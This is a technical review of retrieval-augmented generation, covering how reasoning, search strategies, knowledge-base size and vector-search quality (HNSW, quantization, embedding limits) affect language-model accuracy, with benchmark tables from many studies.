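Retrieval does little for calculation, but it can help with mathematics if it supplies a method. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model scored 88.8% with retrieved text added to the prompt, about the same as without retrieval, and about 91% with retrieved reasoning traces, which show how to work through a problem. The benefit was larger for Qwen3-4B with a limit of 12,000 reasoning tokens, where the traces turned 26.5% of the problems from wrong to right and 2.0% from right to wrong.

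Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, compared reasoning with tools across several kinds of questions. The tools were web search, a Python interpreter and a file reader, so the comparison isn't purely about retrieval. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Set-up | GPQA (graduate science) | AIME (competition mathematics) | MuSiQue (multi-hop facts) |
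|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.9% | 18.3% | 4.0% |
| Reasoning | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% |
| Tools | 39.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| Both | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% |

Reasoning doubled accuracy on mathematics, and tools more than doubled it on multi-hop factual questions. On the science questions, tools made the model worse, whether or not it reasoned. Żywot and colleagues think that careless searching replaced correct knowledge with search results. Tools lowered the larger Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GPQA by 6.5 points without reasoning, but by only 1 point with reasoning.

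### Reasoning over retrieved passages

The simplest way to combine the methods is to retrieve once and let the model reason about what it finds. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made a modest difference without documents and a somewhat larger one with retrieved passages, especially on single-hop questions, where the model needs only one fact but still has to decide which passage to believe.

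Writing out notes doesn't always help, though. In *RankCoT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write step-by-step notes on five passages and then answer from the notes alone. The average score over six question sets fell from 42.2 to 41.2, and accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 29.4% to 26.4%. Notes can leave out a sentence needed for the answer or include a distracting one.

Training the model to write better notes reversed the loss. The model wrote separate notes on each of ten passages, and the researchers labeled the notes good if they contained the right answer and bad if they didn't. They then trained the model to prefer the good notes when it saw several passages together. This taught it to ignore unhelpful passages, and the average score rose to 44.6.

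The study of LLaMA2-7B also suggests that reasoning helps mainly by filtering out irrelevant text. Zhao, Cao and colleagues trained the model on questions with useful documents and four irrelevant ones, using either answers alone or answers with written reasoning that quoted the documents. On HotpotQA with irrelevant documents, the model scored 39.5% when trained with reasoning and 28.7% when trained with answers alone. With only the useful documents, the gap was much smaller, at 54.2% against 52.4%.

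### Searching between reasoning steps

Multi-hop questions often need a second search that depends on the result of the first. A model asked who followed the 10th king of Nepal can search for the 10th king, read that he was Birendra, and then search for Birendra's successor. Researchers call this interleaved retrieval. One method, IRCoT, uses the model's latest sentence of reasoning as the next search query. Another, Search-o1, lets the model write its own queries at any point.

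These methods rely on prompts alone, and with small models they did little better than a single search, or worse. *Search-R1* instead trained a model to search. The model reasons, writes a query between special markers, receives three passages, and repeats this until it gives an answer. It earns a reward only if the final answer is right. The table gives averages over the seven question sets:

| Method | 3B model in *R²-Searcher* | 7B model in *Search-R1* |
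|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 13.5% | 18.1% |
| One search | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| IRCoT | 17.3% | 23.9% |
| Search-o1 | 19.1% | 20.6% |
| Trained to reason, without search | not tested | 27.6% |
| Trained with the *Search-R1* method | 31.0% | 43.1% |
| Trained with the *R²-Searcher* method | 38.1% | not tested |

Training a model to reason without documents brought it almost to the level of an untrained model with one search. Training it to reason and search added another 13 to 16 points. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the multi-hop sets, the trained 7B model reached 19.6%, against 5.8% with a single search.

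The comparison favours the trained models somewhat, because their training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two of the seven sets. Training also teaches a model to give the short answers that exact matching requires. But the 7B model improved on the other five sets too, so familiarity with the questions can't explain all of the gain. The researchers didn't train the model to predict the retrieved text, which it hadn't written. When they trained it to predict that text too, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

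### Deciding whether to search

If retrieved passages can make a model wrong on questions it could already answer, it makes sense to retrieve only when necessary. Asai and colleagues distinguish systems that retrieve once, systems that retrieve every few tokens, and adaptive systems, which retrieve only when they predict that it is needed.

Mallen and colleagues developed an early adaptive method that used the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to retrieve. For each type of question, such as who directed a film, they used sample questions to find the popularity level above which the model did better without retrieval. GPT-3 then retrieved passages only for subjects below that level. The best version, which used passages written by GPT-3 for some questions and retrieved passages for others, reached 46.5% on PopQA, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.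 With keyword search, GPT-3 retrieved for only 40% of questions, which cut costs. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little, because they could answer so few questions without retrieval that they needed it nearly every time.

Page views are only available for questions about a subject with a Wikipedia article, so the method doesn't work for most real requests. Current systems more often leave the decision to the model, and reasoning seems to improve that decision. Żywot and colleagues tested a design in which one model plans the work and hands searches and calculations to helper models. When the planning model reasoned, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, and accuracy on GPQA rose from 42.4% to 58.6%. Reasoning without tools reached only 50.0%, so the lower accuracy that tools had caused on science questions came from poor use of them.

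A model can also search too little. *R²-Searcher* reduced its model's reward for a wrong answer given after only one search, to keep the model from learning to stop there. Without that penalty, average accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%.

### When thinking spoils the search

Reasoning before a search can send the search in the wrong direction. If a model using IRCoT wrongly writes that Mahendra was the 10th king of Nepal, it will then search for Mahendra's successor. The passages it finds will be accurate but will support a wrong answer. *R²-Searcher* describes a similar cycle, in which a failed search leads to flawed reasoning and then to another failed search.

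Its remedy is to make the model check each result before going on. The model picks out the relevant facts and judges whether they are sufficient, incomplete or off topic. If they are off topic, it adds a condition to the next query, such as that the person it is looking for is a pop artist. Without this check, the share of searches that found the answer fell from 58.0% to 51.2%, and accuracy fell from 38.1% to 35.7%.

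Long reasoning can also take the place of searching. *Learning to Program Retrievals* trained Qwen3 models with the *Search-R1* method, with the reasoning mode on or off. With the mode on, the models wrote far more reasoning and made fewer searches. Their accuracy was slightly lower on average and dropped more on several multi-hop sets. Doubling the space for reasoning didn't help, because the models filled it. For prompt-only methods, the reasoning mode generally raised accuracy, especially on multi-hop questions, although Search-o1 did slightly worse with it on single-hop ones.

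The effect of reasoning on scores and speed also depends on which part of a system does it. In the design with a planning model and helpers, a helper has little left to work out once it receives a clear search task. Letting the helpers reason as well as the planner left GPQA and AIME scores unchanged and raised the MuSiQue score by 1 point. Reasoning by the helpers alone made each request 77% slower, compared with 8% for reasoning by the planner alone.

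## How the size of the knowledge base affects answers

A larger knowledge base is more likely to contain the answer to a question, but it also has more irrelevant passages that look relevant. So the chance that the search gives the model a passage with the answer (*g* in the previous section) can rise or fall as the knowledge base grows, depending on what the new documents contain.

### How wrong passages crowd out the right one

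Suppose one passage in a collection contains the answer, and any other passage has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring higher against the question. Among a million passages, about 1 will outrank the right one. Among 100 million, about 100 will, so the right passage drops out of the top ten and the model never sees it. If each passage's chance is independent of the others, the figures are:

| Passages in the collection | Expected number ahead of the right one | Chance that the right one ranks first | Chance that it is in the top ten |
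|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | about 100% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | about 100% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 46% |
| 100 million | 100 | about 0% | about 0% |

The third column follows a formula from Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*. If *p* is the chance that one wrong passage outranks the right one and *n* is the number of passages, then

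chance that some wrong passage ranks first = 1 − (1 − *p*) to the power (*n* − 1).

Real searches get worse more gradually than this, because *p* varies between questions. Reimers and Gurevych mixed the right passages for 6,980 real search queries with strings of random letters. With 100,000 random strings, at least one outranked the right passage for 2.1% of the queries, and with 100 million, for 7.0%. If *p* were the same for every query, a failure rate of 2.1% at the smaller size would imply nearly 100% at the larger one, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of queries with a higher *p*.

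The example also leaves out new passages that contain the answer. Real collections gain some of these as they grow, and any of them can replace the passage that dropped out.

### A collection of 1.4 trillion tokens

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) measured the combined result of both effects. Their collection, MassiveDS, contains about 1.2 trillion tokens of general web pages, plus books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, question forums, computer code, mathematics and biomedical articles. They split the text into passages of up to 256 words and gave the model the three passages closest to each question.

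Building a separate index for every size would have taken too many resources, so the researchers searched the full collection once, kept the 1,000 best passages for each question and deleted some at random. Deleting 90% of the 1,000 gives the same top three as searching a random tenth of the collection, as long as at least three passages remain.

A larger collection gives the model better passages as long as the search tends to rank more useful ones higher. In a random tenth of the collection, the top three passages come from roughly the first 30 places in the full ranking, rather than the first three.

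Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions rose with every increase in the size of the knowledge base and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Llama 2 7B, searching fewer than 100 billion tokens, beat both Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B without retrieval. Accuracy on MMLU also rose steadily, but never enough for a smaller model to overtake a larger one. Results were mixed on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the weaker Llama 2 7B benefited most. The older Pythia models stayed close to guessing on both MMLU and MedQA, however much text they could search.

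A comparison with single sources, all using Llama 2 7B, shows when the extra text mattered:

| Question set | No retrieval | Wikipedia (2018) | Books | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1% | 72.6% | 70.5% | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 26.6% | 34.6% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| MedQA | 36.6% | 38.5% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
| MMLU | 45.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 49.3% |

On Natural Questions, retrieving from MassiveDS worked no better or worse than retrieving from a copy of Wikipedia with a few billion tokens, even though MassiveDS has over a trillion more tokens. Annotators took the reference answers from Wikipedia in 2018, so the copy already held what the model needed. The extra text did no harm, partly because the search still drew mostly on relevant sources. On TriviaQA, whose answers appear more widely on the web, the extra text raised the score by more than 4 points.

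### A larger collection in place of a larger model

If more text raises accuracy, a builder might enlarge the collection and keep a small model. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, tested this with five Qwen3 models and 264 million English web pages, divided into 12 parts of about 22 million each. They searched one part, then two, and so on up to all 12, and always gave the model eight passages. The table shows how often the answers to Natural Questions exactly matched the reference answer:

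| Model | 1 part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.7% | 19.5% | 22.8% | 25.1% |
| 1.7B | 23.7% | 28.3% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| 4B | 28.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| 8B | 30.2% | 33.4% | 35.4% | 35.8% |
| 14B | 32.5% | 34.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

With two parts of the collection, the 4B model beat the 8B model with one, and the 8B model beat the 14B model with one. Very small models needed much more text to catch up. The 0.6B model took about six parts to match the 1.7B model on this set, and ten on TriviaQA. The larger model still did better at any collection size, so using more text in place of a larger model makes sense mainly when storage and search cost less than running the larger model. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching a single part takes about 7 million arithmetic operations per question, compared with 1.7 trillion for the smallest model to write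 its answer. That estimate excludes building and storing the index.

Most of the benefit came from the first part of the collection, which let a model answer 16–21% of the Natural Questions items it couldn't answer alone. The second part added only 3–4 points. Beyond about five parts, or 110 million pages, further gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

A larger knowledge base helped mainly because the eight retrieved passages contained the answer more often. For example, one question asks which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst", and with four parts of the knowledge base the search found a page naming Sprite. The models didn't get better or worse at using the passages, since the ratio of newly answered questions to questions whose passages contained the answer stayed roughly constant across sizes.

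### Adding only background documents

Larger random samples of web text contain both more answers and more noise, so they can't show how much harm the noise does. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two, using 500 questions about 511,959 documents from a fictional company, including emails, chats, tickets and meeting transcripts.

The smallest collection has 1,144 documents. It includes all 722 that the benchmark lists as supporting an answer and 326 traps, which cover the right subject but give a wrong version, date or decision. It also has 99 decoys for questions with no answer in the collection. Every larger collection keeps these documents and adds background documents in a fixed random order. Because the added documents include no listed answer documents or planted traps, a fall in the score comes from competition with the background documents. The design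 doesn't measure one benefit of a larger collection, which is that staff could ask questions the smaller one couldn't answer.

Qwen3.6-27B generated all the answers. Each answer's score is the share of required facts it contains, or zero if the answer as a whole is wrong. BM25 is a long-established keyword method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

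| Method | How it finds text | 1,144 documents | 6,980 | 131,876 | 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 74.7 | 70.1 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| File agent | A model browses folders, searches for words and opens files, in up to 80 steps | 77.4 | 69.9 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
| Vector search | Embeddings | 58.1 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 29.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | A network of facts that a language model extracts beforehand | 66.2 | 58.6 | 41.0 | not built |
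| LinearRAG | A network of names that occur together | 46.2 | 38.8 | 29.8 | not built |
| MS-GraphRAG | A network of names with written summaries | 45.9 | 38.4 | not built | not built |
| LightRAG | A network of names and relations | 48.0 | not built | not built | not built |

Every method did worse as the collection grew. The file agent led at first, was level with BM25 at about 7,000 documents and was 20 points behind it at the largest size. LightRAG was tested only up to 2,254 documents, where it scored 42.5, because the number of tokens it needed grew faster than the collection. Wang, Xu and colleagues estimate that building it for all the documents would take 102 billion input and output tokens.

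The file agent struggled to find documents. At full size, on a sample of 150 questions, it found at least one relevant document for 39% of those with an answer, compared with 72% for BM25. When it did find one, it scored 85.9, compared with 73.8 for BM25. Replacing its file tools with BM25 search raised its score from 36.9 to 69.4 and cut the tokens it read and wrote from 895,000 to 101,000 per question. A single BM25 search scored 54.8 on the same sample. Repeated searching with reasoning in between therefore still helps in a large collection, provided each search ranks all the documents.

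### Keyword search against embeddings

This test favours BM25 because the questions contain exact names and the traps resemble the right documents in meaning, so keyword search may not always overtake embeddings as collections grow. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reworded the questions, BM25 still led vector search by 12 points with 1,144 documents and 10 with 2,254, but they didn't test rewording at larger sizes. They also used a small embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

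Reimers and Gurevych had already found in 2020 that the result depends on how developers train the encoder. They used real web passages and scored each search by 1 divided by the rank of the right passage, or zero if it was below tenth place. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100:

| Method | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
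| Embeddings, trained against random wrong passages | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Embeddings, also trained against wrong passages that share words with the question | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

BM25 overtook the first encoder only at the largest knowledge base size and never overtook the second. The declines look steeper than they are because the data usually marks only one passage per question as correct, even when others also answer it.

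Training the embedding model on the collection's subject seems to help too. *FormBench* (2026) tested searches of patents on chemical formulations and similar mixtures. As the number of irrelevant passages grew from 23,000 to 749,000, ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.497 to 0.235 for an OpenAI embedding model and from 0.746 to 0.512 for a Qwen3 model trained on the subject.

### Narrowing the search

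Another remedy is to search only the part of the collection that suits the question. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) started with a chatbot for the Wyoming Department of Transportation. They kept 32 questions and their answer documents fixed and grew the collection from 54 to 1,128 documents. The share of the top ten passages that came from the right document fell from 75.9% to 28.1%, and the share of answer documents found fell from 97.5% to 75.0%.

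Searching only one category of documents per question was risky, because a wrong choice excludes the answer. On a mixed collection from nine public sources, it lowered the share of correct answers from 78.2% to 56.4%. Combining results from the most likely categories with results from the whole collection raised the share to 82.7%. On the Wyoming documents, the combined search made almost no difference (31.0% correct, against 31.5%), so a cleaner set of passages doesn't guarantee better answers.

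### Why the studies point in different directions

The studies differ mainly in what they added to the knowledge base. Shao et al. and Ning et al. added web text, which often contains new copies of an answer. *BM25 Wins at Scale* and the Wyoming experiment added documents that mostly contained no new copies.

Enlarging the collection can raise or lower the probability that the model receives the answer, which is roughly the chance that the collection contains it times the chance that the search finds it. Suppose growth lowers the chance that the search finds it from 95% to 70%. If growth also raises the chance that the collection contains it from 50% to 90%, the model receives the answer for 63% of questions, up from 48%. If the small collection already covered 90% of questions and growth adds no coverage, the share drops from 86% to 63%.

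Public facts usually appear on many web pages, whereas a decision at a company may appear in one email. Adding more web pages is therefore more likely to help with trivia questions than adding another department's files is to help with a question about that email.

The best system can also change as the collection grows. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) grew a mixed collection from 5,000 to 200,000 documents. Two simpler systems ranked the right documents lower and lower, while two more elaborate ones, which keep and merge more passages, held steady. The best ranking came from a simpler system at 15,000 documents and from an elaborate one at 25,000. The retrieved passages supported the models' answers at least as often in larger collections, perhaps because other documents contained similar information. But this measure doesn't test whether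 an answer is true, so a model that repeats an outdated document would score well.

### Compact collections and questions that need calculation

Builders can also choose what to leave out of a knowledge base. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) filtered a web crawl from 894 billion words to 172 billion and added textbooks, academic papers, mathematics, code and forums to make CompactDS, which has 380 billion words. Llama 3.1 8B did better with CompactDS than with MassiveDS on three of the four groups of MMLU subjects, and searching CompactDS took about 4% as much memory, partly because its index was compressed.

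The table shows accuracy with and without CompactDS. The GPQA and MATH prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in both cases, so the gains on these two benchmarks are in addition to any effect of chain-of-thought.

| Question set | 8B, no retrieval | 8B, CompactDS | 70B, no retrieval | 70B, CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
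| GPQA, physics | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4% | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7% | 29.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

The larger model lost accuracy on all three GPQA subjects, where its knowledge already far exceeded the smaller model's. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, did gain on the hardest GPQA questions (58.1% to 63.1%) and on MATH-500 (91.0% to 93.2%), but each gain is about 10 questions.

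As with the worked solutions in *ThinkRetrieve*, the gain on MATH probably came from text that supplies a method, such as a theorem or a similar problem. The kind of text mattered more than the amount. With the 8B model and three passages per question, the mathematics sources alone raised accuracy on MATH from 46.9% to 52.7%. Eight of the other 11 sources, including computer code and biomedical articles, each lowered it by about 1 to 2 points when used alone. The full collection reached only 50.3% with the same search, so adding the other sources reduced the gain from the mathematics sources. Re-ranking the best candidates with a stronger encoder raised the full collection's accuracy to 55.1%.

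Some of the gain may come from leaked test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that closely matched a test question, but a reworded copy could have survived. Their results also come from competition problems, where knowing a method helps, so they are weak evidence about easy sums like the one about the cafeteria's apples.

They also estimated how much better the 8B model could do with the same text. From 100 retrieved passages per question, they picked the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. Average accuracy on MMLU, MMLU Pro and a set of school and law exams was 55.0% without retrieval, 63.0% with their best ordinary search and 71.2% with the picked passages, slightly above the 70B model without retrieval (70.1%). Nobody could choose passages this way without knowing the answer, and on multiple-choice questions the method may favour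 passages that merely nudge the model towards the right option. The result still suggests that the collection often held useful passages that the search had ranked too low.

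## How the quality of vector search affects answers

Vector search can fail to retrieve a passage containing the answer in two ways. The embeddings may place the passage far from the question, or a fast search may skip it even though it is close. Suppose a system gives the model ten passages, and the passage naming Birendra as the tenth king of Nepal ranks 40th by closeness to the question. The system will leave it out even if it checks every embedding. If the passage ranks third, checking every embedding would find it, but a faster search that skips some embeddings might not.

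Two measures distinguish these failures. Answer-passage recall is the share of known supporting passages that retrieval returns. Search recall is the share of the nearest embeddings that a search returns, whether or not their passages support the answer. A search that checks every embedding has 100% search recall, but its answer-passage recall may still be poor. *VecDBLens* (2026) points out that a fast index can lose relevant passages but can't improve the embeddings.

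### How exact and approximate search work

Exact search multiplies the question's embedding with every embedding in the collection and keeps the highest scores. For 21 million passages with 768 numbers each, that takes about 16 billion multiplications per question. Storage also grows with the collection. In *LEANN* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the embeddings of 60 million Wikipedia passages took up 171 GB. Approximate methods save time by scoring fewer embeddings or by scoring each one with less computation.

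Graph search scores fewer. The most established version is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which works like this:

1. Before any question arrives, the builder's software links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. It arranges the links in layers, and the upper layers hold fewer embeddings with longer links between them.
2. The search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and keeps moving to the linked embedding closest to the question. When no link leads any closer, it drops down a layer and continues.
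3. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest embeddings found so far. It takes the closest one whose links it hasn't followed, scores the neighbours, and adds the good ones to the list.
4. It stops when the closest embedding left to explore is farther away than the worst one on the list.

Keeping a longer list of candidates makes the search miss fewer passages but slows it down. The search can miss a passage close to the question if the only links to it come from embeddings far from the question. Each passage's links take about 256 bytes of memory if it has 64 of them.

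Product quantization reduces the computation needed to score each passage. For example, it can cut an embedding of 768 numbers into 96 pieces of 8 numbers. For each of the 96 positions, the software finds 256 typical pieces, and the index stores only which one is closest. This takes one byte per piece, so the embedding shrinks from 3,072 bytes to 96. The search multiplies the question's embedding with the typical pieces once, then scores each passage by adding up 96 stored results.

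This rounding can hide small differences between passages. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the question about Nepal was at (0.9, 0.1). Passages at (0.80, 0.20) and (0.78, 0.22) would score 0.740 and 0.724 against it. If the index stores both as (0.79, 0.21), both score 0.732, and the search can't rank one above the other. Many systems therefore rescore the best candidates with the full embeddings. *REIS* (Chen, Kakolyris and colleagues, 2025) describes an even cruder method, which keeps a single bit of each number and loses little search recall when rescoring follows.

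Builders often combine compression with clustering. The software sorts the embeddings into groups and searches only the groups whose centres lie closest to the question. *RAG-Stack* (2026) explains that searching more groups raises recall and slows the search, much as a longer list does in HNSW.

In *VecDBLens*, HNSW indexes kept an average of 98.8% of exact search's recall in the top ten results, while clustering with product quantization kept 79.3%. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), compressing each vector component from 32 bits to 8 lowered retrieval quality by about 8–18% under fast HNSW settings, and the search took essentially as long as before.

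### What a missed neighbour costs

Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, varied the two kinds of recall separately. They used Natural Questions and ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with Wikipedia as the knowledge base and ten passages per question. To lower search recall, they shortened the list in a graph search:

| Search recall | Answer-passage recall, ASQA | Answer-passage recall, Natural Questions |
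|---|---|---|
| 100% (exact) | 38.7% | 27.8% |
| 95% | 37.7% | 27.4% |
| 90% | 36.3% | 26.4% |
| 70% | 36.1% | 24.5% |

When the search missed 30% of the true neighbours, answer-passage recall fell by only 2.6 and 3.3 points, or 7% and 12% of the starting values. If the search had dropped neighbours at random and replaced them with useless passages, recall on ASQA would have fallen to about 27%. The substitutes must therefore often have been useful too. This is plausible because the typical answer passage ranked between 7th and 13th, so many lay just outside the top ten.

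The formula for accuracy with retrieval gives a rough idea of how search quality affects answers. Suppose a model is right 65% of the time with the right passage and 25% of the time without it. If the chance of receiving the passage falls 3 points, from 60% to 57%, accuracy falls 1.2 points, from 49.0% to 47.8%. Answer-passage recall isn't quite the same as this chance, because a passage can contain the answer without being on the list of known answer passages.

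Leto and colleagues found that having the right passages mattered far more than whether the search was exact or approximate. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model included the reference answer in 46.7% of its replies without documents, 56.8% with ten passages from exact search, and 84.6% with only the passages known to support the answer. Approximate search might lower accuracy by a point or so, but even exact search left it about 28 points below the result with only the supporting passages.

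Returning more passages helps only up to a point. On ASQA, going from 10 passages to 100 raised answer-passage recall from 38.7% to 69.2%, but accuracy fell from 38.7% to 32.8%. Better embeddings helped more. ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate embedding for each token, raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 64.2% with ten passages.

Citations were more sensitive to search recall than answers were. When Leto and colleagues asked the model to cite its sources on Natural Questions, the share of statements that its citations supported fell from 55.3% at 95% recall to 49.9% at 70%.

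### Answers at a search recall of 40%

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, argue that builders shouldn't aim for high search recall. When embeddings have many dimensions, many passages lie at almost the same distance from a question, so a search can miss a true neighbour and return another passage that is nearly as close. They propose measuring how much farther away the returned passages are than the true neighbours. If the true neighbours lie at a distance of 0.50 and the returned passages at 0.52, the score is 0.50 ÷ 0.52, or 96%, even if the search found none of the true neighbours.

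Researchers tested how search recall affects answers using Llama 3.1 8B on five question sets, with ten passages per question. HNSW rarely misses many of the nearest passages in collections this small, so they simulated the misses. For a recall of 40%, they replaced six of the ten nearest passages with the next-nearest ones. Answer quality hardly changed between 40% and 100% recall. On HotpotQA, BERTScore stayed between 0.75 and 0.76, and the average grade from a language model stayed between 9.13 and 9.19 out of 10.

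BERTScore would probably give high scores to many wrong answers. It matches each token in the reply to the most similar token in the reference answer, using embeddings that reflect the surrounding words, and averages the similarities. The wrong answer "The 10th king of Nepal was Mahendra" would still score high because it differs from the correct sentence only in the name, and both names belong to Nepalese kings and appear in the same place in the sentence.

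The grades should be better at catching such errors, but an average above 9 on multi-hop questions looks generous for a model of this size. The lowest search recall tested was 40%, so the results don't show how far either measure would fall if the model received nothing useful. On two of the five sets, the reference answers came from the same model reading the exact neighbours, so those sets show whether the answers changed rather than whether they were right.

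The simulation also tested fairly mild conditions. The collections held between 3,358 and 78,675 passages, and the next best passage replaced every missed neighbour. Real indexes can perform worse than this. When Wang, Liu and colleagues compressed the embeddings of their 60 million passages to about the size of their own compact index, search recall fell to about 20%. Answers were clearly less accurate than at 90% recall, particularly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

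### When exact search was much better

Quinn, Nouri and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They compared exact search with two settings of a tuned HNSW index on Natural Questions, using 50 GB of Wikipedia embeddings. The table shows how much accuracy fell with approximate search, apparently relative to the accuracy with exact search.

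| Model | Drop with 1 passage | Drop with 16 passages |
|---|---|---|
| FiDT5 (220 million parameters, trained on this question set) | 22.6–34.0% | 13.6–22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8–53.4% | 38.4–42.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.0–51.5% | 38.4–45.2% |

Exact search took up to 97% of the total time per question, but the best approximate setting was only 2.5 times faster. Giving the model more passages didn't make up for a less careful search, because the model then had more to read. With FiDT5, using 16 passages from a better search gave slightly more accurate answers than using 128 from a worse one, and let the system answer more than twice as many questions per second. Quinn and colleagues use these results to argue for a memory device they designed to speed up exact search.

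The number of passages explains some of the difference between these results and those of Leto and colleagues. With one passage, a single miss can make the answer wrong, and the drops were smaller with 16. The question set can't explain the difference, since both studies used Natural Questions and Wikipedia.

The prompt and the scoring probably matter too. Quinn and colleagues told the Llama models to answer only if they were "completely sure", so a missing passage would often lead to no answer. In the earlier calculation, if the model is never right without the passage, a 3-point loss in retrieval lowers accuracy by about 2 points instead of 1.2. Quinn and colleagues also scored answers by how much of the reference text appeared in them, which is much stricter than BERTScore.

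None of this is enough to halve accuracy. By the same formula, accuracy can halve only if the chance of receiving a useful passage falls by at least half, provided the model uses passages equally well in both cases. In the test by Leto and colleagues, a search recall of 70% lowered answer-passage recall by only 7–12%. The indexes that Quinn and colleagues built must have lowered it far more. One reason may be that the two studies used different embedding models, since Quinn and colleagues note that approximate search works better on data that falls into clear clusters.

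Two indexes with the same average search recall can also differ in how often they miss every passage that contains the answer. Suppose a search should return the ten passages nearest to each of 100 questions, and two of each ten contain the answer. One index misses one passage on every question, and another misses all ten on ten questions but none on the rest. Both have an average recall of 90%, but the first always returns at least one passage with the answer, while the second returns none for ten questions. *Towards Robustness* (2025) found this kind of difference between real indexes. A cluster-based index with an average recall of 80% led to about the same answer accuracy as HNSW at 90%. The share of questions that reached a minimum recall predicted accuracy better than average recall did.

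Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis removed the same number of neighbours from every question, so their test left out the worst case, in which some questions lose most of their neighbours. A builder can check a collection for this by running both exact search and the faster index on a few hundred sample questions and counting the questions that lose most of their neighbours under the index.

### What a single embedding can't represent

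Exact search still depends on embeddings that place the right passages near the question. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that embeddings of a fixed size can't do this for every possible set of passages.

Suppose a collection has *n* passages and a search returns the top *k*. For every possible set of *k* passages, there should be some question that returns exactly that set, with each of its passages scoring at least 2γ higher than all the others. Questions that return different sets must then have embeddings at least 2γ apart, and only so many points fit that far apart in a space with *d* dimensions, where *d* is the amount of numbers in an embedding. This gives

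number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ) to the power *d*.

With 100 passages and *k* = 2, there are 4,950 possible pairs. With a score gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), the right-hand side is 11 to the power *d*. Embeddings of three numbers allow at most 1,331 pairs and embeddings of four allow at most 14,641, so each embedding needs at least four numbers. With the same gap, each embedding needs at least 425 numbers for the top 100 of a million passages and at least 3,296 for the top 1,000. Embeddings in large web searches usually have fewer than 1,000 numbers.

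The real requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a program adjust the embeddings without requiring them to represent language, each embedding still needed more than 18 numbers to cover every pair of 100 passages. Extrapolating from such small tests suggests that 1,024 numbers would cover every pair for about 4 million passages.

Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each answered by two of 50,000 short descriptions of people. The leading single-embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right descriptions in their top 100 results, while BM25, the keyword method, was nearly perfect. But when the researchers replaced the items in a small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

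The size of the embeddings can't fully explain the failure. The small version of LIMIT has 46 descriptions, and freely adjusted embeddings with only 12 numbers can represent all its pairs, yet models whose embeddings have thousands of numbers failed on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) suggests that models have trouble learning where to place new questions. After training, single-embedding models handled the training questions well but not new ones. Other work, cited in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), recovered much of the loss on LIMIT by training for the task.

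Agarwal and colleagues therefore built a harder test, a shop with 50,000 products and requests that combine alternatives, such as a jacket that is red or orange and also waterproof or windproof. Models with one embedding per token did 2 to 10 times as well as single-embedding models before training on the task and about twice as well afterwards. The researchers also prove that, for some families of such requests, single embeddings must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while sets of embeddings grow much more slowly.

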